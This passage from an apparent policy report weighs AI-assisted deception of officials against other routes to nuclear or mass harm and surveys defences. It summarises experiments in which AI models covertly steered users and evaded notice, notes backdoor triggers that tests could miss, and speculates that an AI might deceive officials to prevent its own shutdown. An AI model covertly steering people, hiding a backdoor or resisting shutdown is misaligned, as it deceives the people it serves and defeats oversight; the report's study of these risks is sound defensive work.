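An AI adviser could have a trusted identity and steadily select which true facts to present, so it is the best current test of whether anyone would notice slow bias. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to one of five AI models, which in some groups had instructions to promote those books.

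| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

In the accuracy column, anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero, and most people noticed none. Only 14.6 per cent reported bias when the AI was hiding its aim. Hiding the aim also made the AI less persuasive, so a deceiver would have to choose between a stronger effect and a smaller chance of discovery. A defence minister's staff might look harder for bias than these shoppers, who were choosing an inexpensive book and had no reason to suspect hostile influence.

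*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI adviser's manner, such as how often it uses threats or appeals to guilt, would be an unreliable sign that it is steering someone. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, studied their company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They instructed one version to use manipulative tactics and the other not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

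In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3 per cent of the first version's replies and 8.8 per cent of the second's. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or actions, and on most measures both had more effect than one-sided information cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. The second version, which was told to stay truthful, more closely resembles a biased adviser, and a monitor that looked for obvious manipulation would not have flagged most of its replies.

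An auditor who knows what to look for can detect influence better from people's choices than from the system's style. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, customers chose sponsored books 40.7 per cent of the time, against an expected 20 per cent. Someone with the list of sponsored books would need only a few dozen customers' choices to notice the difference, but each customer saw only one conversation and so could not see the pattern. Salvi and colleagues point out that such a system is difficult to audit without its logs and instructions, which an outsider would not normally have.

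A national leader also makes few comparable choices, and nobody knows what the leader would have chosen with an honest adviser. An auditor could instead put thousands of test questions to a copy of the software and look for bias. But the models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers when asked the same question again, so a small bias would be hard to tell from ordinary inconsistency. The questions would also have to cover the right subject, because an adviser biased only about one rival state could pass every test that left that state out. Akbulut and colleagues found that results from finance, health and public policy did not predict one another, and none of their tests concerned war.

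## Comparison with direct technical routes

An attacker who wanted mass death might prefer a direct technical route, which acts on machines or materials and does not depend on an official's judgement. The main routes in published assessments are breaking into a nuclear command system, feeding false data to warning sensors, making and releasing a pathogen, and attacking critical infrastructure such as power grids. The same questions apply to these routes and to influence operations: what access and skill the attacker needs, who could stop the attack, how likely somebody is to discover it, how well the attacker can control the result, and how many people might die.

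### Breaking into nuclear command

An intruder could, in principle, launch a nuclear weapon by taking over its command system, without deceiving a leader. Lindsay (2019) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that the difficulties of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". The attacker would have to explore the network for a long time, find specialists who understood the enemy's weapons, and rehearse the operation until commanders trusted it. They would also have to predict how the enemy's officers would react when equipment failed. During the intrusion, they would need a link to their malicious software to monitor it and send new instructions, and defenders could find that link as well.

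Lindsay's benchmark is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. Stuxnet took years of preparation and large intelligence resources, and he expects the command system of a working arsenal to be even harder to attack than a fuel plant. Groups without state backing are therefore unlikely to have much ability to attack one. The most likely intruder is another nuclear-armed state, because it would want its own forces as insurance in case the operation failed. Lindsay thinks the most dangerous pairing is a skilled cyber power against a state with a small arsenal and weak defences, such as the United States against North Korea.

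Most states that broke in would want to spy on the enemy's missiles or disable them, not launch them. Lindsay describes 21 ways in which cyber operations could lead to nuclear use, but he rates only four as plausible and stresses that all 21 are very unlikely. He considers the "cyber commitment problem" the most dangerous. In this scenario, one state secretly disables its rival's missiles but cannot reveal this, because the rival would repair them. In a crisis, neither state gives way, because the rival believes its missiles work and the intruder believes they don't. A false belief about their own forces could then lead the rival's leader into a war, even though nobody sent them a false message.

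Discovering an intrusion can also be dangerous. Exposing the hoax call to President Zardari calmed Pakistani officials, but officers who find malware in a command network during a crisis may become more alarmed. Spies and saboteurs break in by the same methods, so the officers cannot tell whether the intruder only wanted information, and they may conclude that a first strike is coming.

### False data and lost trust

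False sensor data causes harm only if a person or an automated system acts on it. When that person is an officer, falsifying the data overlaps with influence operations.

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) judges from the structure of the networks that command posts are the most dangerous targets for such an attack but the least likely to be compromised. Command posts are few and have few links, so losing one could cripple the whole system. But to reach one, an attacker would have to tap cables on the defender's territory or intercept encrypted signals within line of sight. Modern sensors are numerous and varied, so an attacker would need a separate way into each type, and software that compares many sources can discard one strange reading. Exceptions include a launch site that only one sensor watches and a batch of sensors from one manufacturer that share a flaw.

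The centres that combine data from many sensors are easier to reach than command posts and more valuable than any one sensor. If an attacker cut a centre's power, a backup generator would probably restore it. Schneider worries more about an attacker who alters the data, because the centre keeps working and officers keep relying on its data. She considers the algorithms that sort the data particularly easy to manipulate, and few operators understand them well enough to notice tampering. She concludes that attacks on data are more likely than attacks on weapons or command posts, and that this makes them the most dangerous overall.

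She argues that officers may either believe the altered data or discover the tampering and distrust everything else on their screens. Distrust leads to nuclear use only through further steps. A government that doubts its warning system might put its forces on alert or let lower-ranking commanders decide whether to fire. A small fault or a confusing message could then be enough to cause a launch.

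Distrust can also make people more careful. Lindsay points out that anyone who predicts escalation must explain why leaders who had lost confidence in their systems would not back down. Schneider herself writes that people have so far been overly cautious about nuclear false alarms. In the wargame she ran with two colleagues, no team that knew only of its own vulnerability used nuclear weapons. Lindsay counts hundreds, perhaps thousands, of false alarms in the history of nuclear command. None led to a launch, though he leaves open whether that was due to luck or good organisation. Altered data therefore seems most dangerous while officers still believe it.

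An AI adviser would give an attacker another way to alter what a leader learns, leaving the leader's authority and codes untouched. In 2017 the research organisation RAND held three workshops on AI and nuclear war. Geist and Lohn (2018) report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that some participants thought an adviser that had proved effective could reduce human error and miscalculation. But many feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable one by hacking it, corrupting its training data or manipulating the information it received. One group, which included a prominent AI researcher, thought that most machine-learning systems are inherently vulnerable to such subversion.

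### Pathogens and infrastructure

Someone who releases a pathogen does not need an official's order or a state's arsenal, but they do need to obtain or design the organism, produce it, turn it into a weapon and spread it. A supplier, a colleague or an accomplice could notice at any of these stages. After a release, doctors would notice the outbreak but might never learn who caused it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) suggests that AI could lead to biological weapons that take effect only after a long delay, which would make them very hard to trace. Someone who fired a nuclear missile could not expect to stay hidden, because satellites detect launches and scientists can analyse the debris.

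AI may reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but there is little evidence on how much. Generous and his co-authors, writing for Los Alamos National Laboratory in November 2025, saw early signs that AI could help people make pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They did not think it yet let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society, but said this might reflect only the technology of the time. The one randomised laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners with such work found no statistically significant effect, though this does not rule out a modest benefit. The trial tested models from mid-2025, so its result may not apply to newer ones. Trained biologists may be a greater worry than beginners, because they might need AI's help with only one or two obstacles.

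Hackers have already attacked electricity grids. Lindsay considers the possibility that a large attack on electricity, nuclear power plants or air traffic control could cause significant loss of life. But he writes that cyber operations generally do little or no damage, and that victims can often repair the effects once they find the cause. To kill several hundred thousand people, an attacker would probably have to cut power over a wide area and keep it off, despite engineers' repairs, until water supplies, food deliveries and hospitals failed. A smaller attack could still lead to a catastrophe if the victim's government retaliated with weapons, but then most of the deaths would result from an official's decision.

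AI probably helps hackers more than it helps people who deceive officials. Generous and colleagues argue that AI changes what it takes to solve any problem whose solutions are easy to check, because a system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. Much hacking is like this, since an attacker can test a method on a copy of the target's software. But someone who forges a message to a president can find out whether it works only by sending it, and a failed attempt puts the president's staff on guard.

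AI has become much better at hacking since Generous and colleagues wrote, so their judgement about small groups is now less reassuring for infrastructure. But a capable system may still need somebody's cooperation. For example, one AI agent needed a software maintainer's cooperation and failed to get it through pressure.

### The five routes side by side

The entries in this table are judgements based on published assessments. Nobody has measured the five routes on a common scale.

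| Route | Access and skill needed | Who could stop it | Chance of discovery | Control over the outcome | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing an official | A way to reach the official or their staff; knowledge of their habits and procedures | Staff, advisers, the official, and those who carry out the order | High within days for a forgery, low within minutes; low for slow bias | Poor, because the official chooses the response | Usually none; at worst, nuclear war |
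| Intruding into nuclear command | Years of work by a leading intelligence service | Network defenders and launch crews | Considerable during a long intrusion | Poor, and discovery may itself cause alarm | Usually lost secrets or disabled weapons; at worst, nuclear war |
| Feeding false data to sensors | Access to several types of sensor or to a processing centre | Warning officers, advisers and the leader | High if other sensors disagree; lower if the attacker alters the combined data | Poor, because officers may dismiss the data or distrust everything | Usually a false alarm; at worst, nuclear war |
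| Releasing a pathogen | Biological expertise, materials and a laboratory | Suppliers and accomplices beforehand; health workers afterwards | Moderate beforehand; the outbreak is obvious, its author may not be | Almost none once it spreads | From a few deaths to billions |
| Attacking infrastructure | Skilled hackers with access to control systems | Network defenders, operators and repair crews | The effects are obvious, the author less so | Fair at first, poor if failures spread | Usually disruption; mass death only if outages are wide and long |

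Influencing an official takes the least equipment, because the weapons and the crews already exist. It also depends the most on other people's decisions, since a president can refuse to believe a message and an officer can question an order. A pathogen can spread without anyone's cooperation, and it has the highest possible death toll. Breaking into a command system avoids some human judgement but requires skills that very few organisations have.

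An attacker could combine routes, for example by timing a hoax call to coincide with a false missile warning, but both deceptions would have to work at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a call has a one-in-ten chance of being believed, that false sensor data has a one-in-twenty chance, and that the failure of either exposes both. Both would then succeed one time in 200. If a leader who believed the call alone would order a strike one time in 1,000, a leader who believed both would have to order one more than one time in 50 for the combination to be more likely to cause a strike than the call alone. That is quite possible in a crisis, though the attacker would also need the skills for both deceptions and would leave investigators two sets of evidence.

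### RAND on AI and human extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) also compares several routes to disaster. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and examined whether it could succeed through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate.

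Vermeer's team considered three ways AI might bring about nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI might gain control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely through computer networks in a future when safeguards were weak. Or an AI might deceive the people who make nuclear decisions. The team divided this deception into "soft" disinformation, such as messages about an adversary that convince leaders a strike is necessary, and "hard" disinformation, such as manipulated technical data. Soft disinformation resembles the slow shaping of a leader's views, and hard disinformation is the attack on data that Schneider fears most.

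The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight. There are too many people, spread too widely, to target directly. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

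Vermeer and his colleagues were less reassured by the other scenarios. They judged that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100 per cent lethal, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could organise their production in secret. In every scenario, the AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the necessary physical systems, hide what it was doing while persuading people to help, and be able to keep operating without human maintenance. So even the technical routes would depend partly on influencing people, though they might be factory managers rather than presidents.

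Extinction is a very demanding standard. By Vermeer's figures, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people, or about eight billion, would still leave more than 800,000 alive.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) criticises this threshold. The Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone directly, because it could take control first and then do as it liked over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of nine million to surrender. It also notes that the RAND team took two of the nuclear routes seriously, namely deceiving people with authority over the weapons and seizing control of the systems. The Observatory finds it "hardly comforting" that the team excluded both from its list of extinction threats only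 because it thought humanity would survive a single nuclear winter.

A commenter on the Observatory's article defended RAND, saying its researchers had deliberately chosen a narrow question and were not trying to offer comfort about nuclear war. That is fair, but it also means their conclusion cannot reassure anyone worried about several hundred thousand deaths, or several hundred million. The Observatory's argument has a gap, because Germany was already invading the Netherlands when it bombed Rotterdam, and an AI would need a comparable way to enforce a surrender. Neither RAND nor the Observatory estimates how likely an AI is to deceive an official into using a nuclear weapon.

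### Misperception and machine-made decisions

The guest commentary that AI Frontiers published in June 2026 compares likelihoods, though without numbers. It argues that researchers and funders have spent too much effort on the fear that AI will order a nuclear launch, when AI is more likely to lead people to misjudge one another. An AI trusted with launch decisions would have to withstand enemies manipulating its data, which has proved very hard to achieve, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. An American law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to start a nuclear war.

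Misperception can lead to war without anyone giving AI that authority. The commentary cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and suggests that these errors contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Before 1914, many leaders thought that railways and fast-firing guns favoured the attacker, which encouraged them to go to war quickly. The commentator sees a similar belief about AI today. This belief is harder to check than a missile gap, because analysts can count an enemy's missiles but cannot reliably measure what its AI will do in battle. A deceiver could exploit this by forging a report about a rival's AI, which would be difficult to disprove.

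AI's role in the steps before a launch decision is less settled. Participants in the discussions behind FAS's *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to use more AI in nuclear command. Four of the five major nuclear powers had agreed that humans should control nuclear decisions, but they had not agreed on what this meant in practice. Advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) were concerned that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient. A president could order a strike because of a forged report without breaking a commitment to human control.

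AI Frontiers also uses "misperception" broadly, to cover overconfidence, faulty software and leaders who exaggerate their own strength as well as deliberate deception. Even if the commentary is right that people's mistakes are the greater danger, influence operations would account for only some of those mistakes.

### Who would choose to deceive an official

A state would probably deceive a rival's officials to gain an advantage short of war, not to cause a catastrophe. Deception is cheap and deniable. It also lets the state hold back its best computer intrusions, which lose their value once the victim discovers them and repairs the flaw. The state would accept having little control over the outcome because it expected, perhaps wrongly, that the effects would be small.

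A third party that wanted two other states to fight has a stronger reason to take this route, but Lindsay is sceptical of such plots because the third party would have to expect some benefit from a nuclear war and its targets would have to be gullible and impulsive. Lindsay adds that so few organisations can break into nuclear command that investigators would have a short list of suspects. That objection applies to hackers but hardly to hoaxers, as the unresolved question of who called Zardari suggests. A group that wanted mass death might prefer a pathogen if it had biologists and a laboratory. Without them, it might try deception because it had few other options, even though the attempt would probably fail.

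An AI system with aims of its own is the most speculative of these attackers. It could send messages without a body, a laboratory or a supply of materials. Generous and colleagues cite research in which AI models deceived their overseers and out-argued people, and they warn that threats of retaliation might not deter a system outside human control. But a general nuclear war would destroy the power stations and data centres that such a system needed. The RAND team thought that this infrastructure would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, so an AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to avoid such a war, at least until it could manage without human maintenance. It might still try to influence officials for a smaller purpose, such as preventing its own shutdown or turning a government against a rival developer, and misjudge how they would respond. No AI system is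 known to have tried, for its own ends, to get an official to use a weapon.

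## Defences and the evidence that they work

A false message usually passes through several people before it leads to an order, and any of them can stop it. Staff can check who sent it, analysts can compare it with other evidence, and a leader can wait or may have to get someone else's agreement. If these defences fail, another government may expose the lie before the fighting escalates. Governments already use several of these defences, but there is no public record of any being tested with officials who control nuclear weapons. The evidence comes from a few incidents, experiments on other people, and reasoning about how the procedures should work.

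### Checking the sender

Call-back verification means confirming a message by contacting its supposed sender through a separate channel already known to be genuine. For example, an aide who gets a call from someone claiming to be a foreign minister takes the message, hangs up and rings the ministry on a number from the office's own records. This works even against a perfect voice clone, because the aide doesn't have to judge the voice. The best evidence for identity checks is the 2008 hoax, which succeeded in Islamabad, where staff skipped the checks, and failed in Washington.

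According to Dawn, Pakistan's rule was to call back "on the given number", so an impostor who gave his own number would have answered the call himself. The requirement to consult diplomats first was more valuable because they had their own ways to reach the real minister.

Calling back takes a few minutes and may offend a genuine caller. Staff also need a rule for when nobody answers. Someone who blocks the line could get a forged message accepted if staff treat silence as confirmation, or suppress a true warning if they treat it as proof of forgery.

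Governments can do some of this work in advance by setting up a hotline, which both sides install and test before a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union opened theirs in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text, which gave translators time and left a written record. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help a damaged US ship, the Liberty, and were not joining the fighting. Nobody can know how Soviet commanders would have interpreted those flights without the message.

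Hotlines often fail because people do not use them. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and took two days to admit it publicly. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Better encryption would not have helped in either case. Authentication also does not stop a caller from lying, as the "dirty bomb" calls of 2022 showed.

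The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian research organisation, has proposed a crisis link called CATALINK for the leaders of several nuclear-armed states. Each leader would have a simple, secure messaging device. The network would send messages by many routes, so that some would still get through after a cyberattack or the first nuclear explosions. The designers favour open hardware and software, which rival governments could inspect. The Federation of American Scientists cites CATALINK as a concept others could build on, but there is no public sign that any government has adopted it. It would be most useful when leaders needed to reassure each other and ordinary lines were down. But governments would have to trust shared equipment that intelligence services would try to break into, and leaders would still have to believe the messages they received.

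### Content provenance

For pictures and recordings, the equivalent of checking the sender is content provenance, a cryptographic record of a file's origin and edits. A camera computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key. Editing software adds a signed entry for each change. A viewer's software then checks the signatures with the matching public keys. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

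Some Leica, Sony and Nikon cameras and Google's Pixel 10 phones can attach a signed record of origin to a photograph, but most phones in use cannot. Many websites and messaging apps delete the record when someone uploads a file, and a screenshot does not preserve it. An official can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing record. A valid record identifies the device or program that made the file, but it cannot show whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption. Signing can also fail. Nikon withdrew its certificates in 2025 after a user showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken.

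The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-made content so that software can recognise it, but a hostile intelligence service running its own model can ignore that rule. Provenance records, such as digital signatures, seem more promising for proving that something is genuine. If Iran's government had routinely signed its statements, a journalist who checked could have seen within minutes that the false Vahidi quotation of 2026 had no signature. No provenance record is publicly known to have stopped an official from acting on a forgery.

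### Independent sources and dissent

Once a message has reached the staff, whether other evidence supports it matters more than who sent it. Dual phenomenology is the strictest form of this defence, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 are good evidence that it works. But two sources are not fully independent if their data shares a path. Suppose, with invented figures, that a deceiver has a one-in-20 chance of fooling the satellites and an independent one-in-20 chance of fooling the radars. The deceiver would fool both one time in 400. If all the data also passes through one processing centre, which the deceiver has a one-in-50 chance of corrupting, the total risk rises to about one in 45. More sensors would hardly reduce that risk, because nearly all of it comes from the centre.

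Analysts have to trace each intelligence report to its origin. By doing so in 1967, Egypt would have learned that its several warnings all came from the Soviet government. Tracing takes time, and intelligence services dislike revealing their sources even to allies, as the Germans' handling of Curveball showed.

A leader can also give someone the job of arguing that a message is false. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for this purpose after the surprise attack of 1973, yet Israel failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023. In the older cases, someone usually did dissent. An Egyptian general reported that there were no Israeli brigades, and CIA officers said they had warned about Curveball, but nobody above them had to answer their objections. Requiring decision-makers to reply to objections in writing might therefore achieve more than appointing another official critic.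 This suggestion rests on a handful of failures, and cases in which dissent succeeded leave fewer traces.

AI could draft the opposing case with little effort, but the simulated players in Lamparth and colleagues' wargame hardly ever disagreed. A critic that works from the same corrupted files will also repeat the original mistake.

### Warning and practice

Warning people about manipulation helps them notice it more than it helps them resist it, as Salvi and colleagues found in a shopping experiment. Training people to spot deepfakes has also helped only modestly.

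Practising the call-back procedure may work better than training staff to spot fakes. An organiser could place an unannounced fake call to a minister's office and record whether the staff rang back, how long they took and who told them to skip the check. That would test the step at which the Pakistani staff failed, and it would measure what people do rather than what they think they would do. A drill can be mistaken for a real event, as the 1979 training tape was, so the organisers would have to keep drills away from live warning systems. Someone whom the staff could reach would also have to know that the call was a test.

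### Testing an AI adviser

AI advisers need their own tests. Lin lists conditions under which AI is less risky in nuclear work and makes a rough first attempt to apply them. Three of the functions he considers affect what a leader hears.

| Condition | Situation monitoring | Planning | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stakes are relatively low | No | Yes | No |
| Commercial firms do something similar | Yes | Yes | Yes, with reservations |
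| A person has time to review the output | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone can check the output against the facts | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Operators can separate the AI from the rest of the system | Depends | Sometimes | No |
| There are ways to limit the worst failures | Depends | Yes | No |

Lin answers "yes" to whether situation monitoring leaves time for review. That seems optimistic for missile warning, where American teams have about three minutes between the first detection and their report. His distinction between facts and intentions is more useful, because testers can check whether a system correctly counted the missiles in a photograph, but often nobody can establish what a foreign leader intended.

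Testers can look for bias by asking a copy of the software the same question about different countries, or by planting a forged report among genuine ones and seeing what the software recommends. Suppose an uncorrupted version recommends an alert in 10 per cent of test cases and a corrupted version in 12 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 3,800 answers from each version for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the corrupted version recommended an alert in 20 per cent of cases, they would need only about 200 from each. A computer can produce thousands of answers quickly, so testers can detect even a small bias if they ask about the right subject and have an uncorrupted version for comparison.

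Tests would miss some tampering. For example, a model could behave normally until it encountered a particular phrase or date. Testers can compare a hash of the installed software with a hash of the version they tested. This would expose a replaced file, but not false documents that the system read later.

The Federation of American Scientists has called for tests of nuclear-related AI that include deliberate manipulation and cover people and software working together. American law now requires some testing. LawAI, a legal research group, says the defence authorisation act for 2026 contains a framework for assessing AI models and security requirements for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys. Section 6602 requires intelligence agencies to track and test their AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. These duties make it harder for the Pentagon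 to meet its aim of putting new models into service within 30 days of release, because each new version may need testing again.

### More time, or a second person

Most corrections in known cases took hours or days, so a longer decision window would make it much harder for a deceiver to succeed. Lin suggests gaining time by limiting weapons that shorten the window. States could ban submarine missiles that fly on low, fast paths, weapons that strike the ground from space, and anti-satellite weapons, which can blind warning systems. He thinks a verifiable agreement on AI in nuclear command is unlikely, partly because governments disagree about what counts as AI, but that limits on these weapons may be possible. The bans would preserve or add minutes at best.

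A government can gain hours to check a warning, without anyone else's agreement, by deciding in advance not to fire its silo-based missiles on warning alone. Human checks in 1979 and 1983 exposed false alarms within minutes, which suggests that even a short delay helps against a crude false alarm. A forgery designed to survive the first few minutes would require a longer delay. The drawback of waiting is that a real attack might destroy the silos.

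Requiring a second person's consent adds a second judgement, but its value depends on what that person knows. If each of two officials has a one-in-four chance of believing a forged report and they judge it independently, both will believe it one time in 16. If they hear the same briefing, and the second believes the report four times in five when the first does, both will believe it one time in five, only slightly less often than the one in four for one official alone.

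Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University have proposed that, before any first use of nuclear weapons, the US defence secretary should certify that the order is genuine and the attorney general that it is legal. If the president had been deceived, the order would still be genuine and the attorney general would apply the law to the same false facts, so the rule would help mainly by forcing a conversation. To guard against deception, a consent rule would have to give the second official separate advisers and the right to question the evidence. There is no public case of a formal consent rule stopping a deceived head of state, although an officer's objection prevented the use of a Soviet nuclear torpedo in 1962.

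### Human control of a deceived human

Governments have given more public attention to another rule, that a human, not a machine, must decide. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces both parts of that section of the US defence authorisation act for 2025. In the first part, Congress gives its opinion that AI can make strategic communications and early-warning networks more secure, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of weapons. It adds that the military must take particular care not to make its most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

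In the other part, Congress states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how the weapons work, how communications from command authorities are validated, or the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes this section as the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and says it ensures human control. Encode is an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, and its description is stronger than the text supports. The section contains no prohibition, penalty or duty to report, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear. It protects orders passed down from the president but, beyond the general call for care, does little to protect the information passed up the chain of command.

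President Biden and President Xi made a shorter commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary repeated the point. The readout mentions no inspections and does not define human control.

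Both texts leave a gap that a deceiver can use. Suppose a forged report enters an intelligence file, an AI system summarises it, an officer briefs the president from the summary, and the president reads out the launch code. Humans would have taken every step that Section 1638 protects and made the decision, as Biden and Xi agreed, but they would have relied on forged information. Lin asks what "in the loop" means if the president learns everything from screens driven by GPT. He also cites a broader American commitment to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. He argues that even this wording does not guarantee good judgement. The human who informs the president can also be deceived.

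Requiring human control is still worthwhile as a protection against other failures. A false signal cannot lead to a missile launch unless someone believes it, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did not. Governments also give up little by accepting the rule, since none openly wants a machine to decide.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. The draft's planned repository of system failures and near misses could do more against deception, because investigators could compare incidents that look trivial on their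 own. Congress had not agreed on the act by mid-November 2026, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement he described would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but this is one official's account, given in a television interview. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump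 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

### Exposing a lie after its release

Publicly exposing an influence operation takes too long to affect a decision made in seven minutes, but it can still prevent a later one. How quickly a false claim can be corrected depends on preparation. When Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile in 2018, it took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. NTI's *Deep Fakes and Dead Hands* uses that alert to argue that social media companies should include nuclear scenarios in their crisis plans.

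Governments sometimes expose a planned deception before it is carried out. In February 2022 the United States announced that Russia was planning a fake video as a pretext for invading Ukraine. The warning may have spoiled the pretext, but Russia invaded anyway. Such announcements can reveal how an intelligence service gets its information.

Fact-checkers worked quickly in the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, using satellite images and tracing old footage, but South Asian Voices, an online magazine of the Stimson Center, reports that they faced several obstacles. India temporarily blocked The Wire, an independent news site, after it cited a Pakistani claim about a downed Indian jet. Alt News, a fact-checking site, faced lawsuits and harassment, and the chatbot Grok gave wrong answers to people trying to check stories. Governments that block each other's media during a crisis also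 block some of the corrections. The magazine suggests joint watchdogs to flag AI-made falsehoods, with safeguards against censorship, but two governments that were both spreading false claims would have trouble working together.

### The American closures

Finding out who is behind an operation is a job for counter-intelligence. The United States closed or cut most of its specialised offices for countering foreign influence in 2025. Congress had already let funding for the State Department's Global Engagement Center lapse in December 2024, according to Lawfare. The centre's successor closed in April 2025. Critics had accused the original centre of censoring American conservatives, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the closure as a return to free-speech principles, ASIS International reported.

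On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, CyberScoop (2025) reported. In her memo, she cited more pressing priorities and the risk that prosecutors would abuse their discretion. The same day, the Department of Homeland Security put on leave at least seven people at its cybersecurity agency, CISA, who worked against foreign disinformation, according to the Daily Herald.

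In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, cut back the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which brought together intelligence on foreign influence operations. Her office, ODNI, argued in a fact sheet that it had become bloated, that some of its functions were redundant and that intelligence had become politicised. The Cipher Brief rejects any comparison between the centre's work and censorship, and credits it with helping to uncover Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations during the 2024 election. Just Security adds that the centre did not recommend censoring particular sources, and that a 2019 law prevents its formal closure until 2028.

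Alliance for Securing Democracy's *What Just Happened* called it the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference. Many of its duties have since moved to other offices, a change the Brennan Center regards as fragmentation. The FBI and the State Department can still investigate and warn. Both did so about impersonators of senior officials in May and July 2025, after their specialised units had closed. The military also has hackers who can act against foreign operators. One source told CNN (2026) that an American hacking campaign had slowed Russian trolls before the 2024 election, although the trolls kept producing content until polling day.

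These offices mainly watched operations aimed at voters, so their loss probably matters less for a forged call to a president than for a slow campaign. It is harder to notice that an invented institute, a flattering adviser and a stream of selected stories belong to one operation when the evidence is spread across different offices. No one has published a comparison of detection before and after the cuts.

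European governments have kept such bodies and added new ones. The European Union's diplomatic service has tracked Russian disinformation since 2015. France created VIGINUM, which looks for foreign interference online, in 2021, and Sweden set up a Psychological Defence Agency in 2022. In November 2025 the European Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to connect such work. The public work of these bodies is also mostly about elections and public debate.

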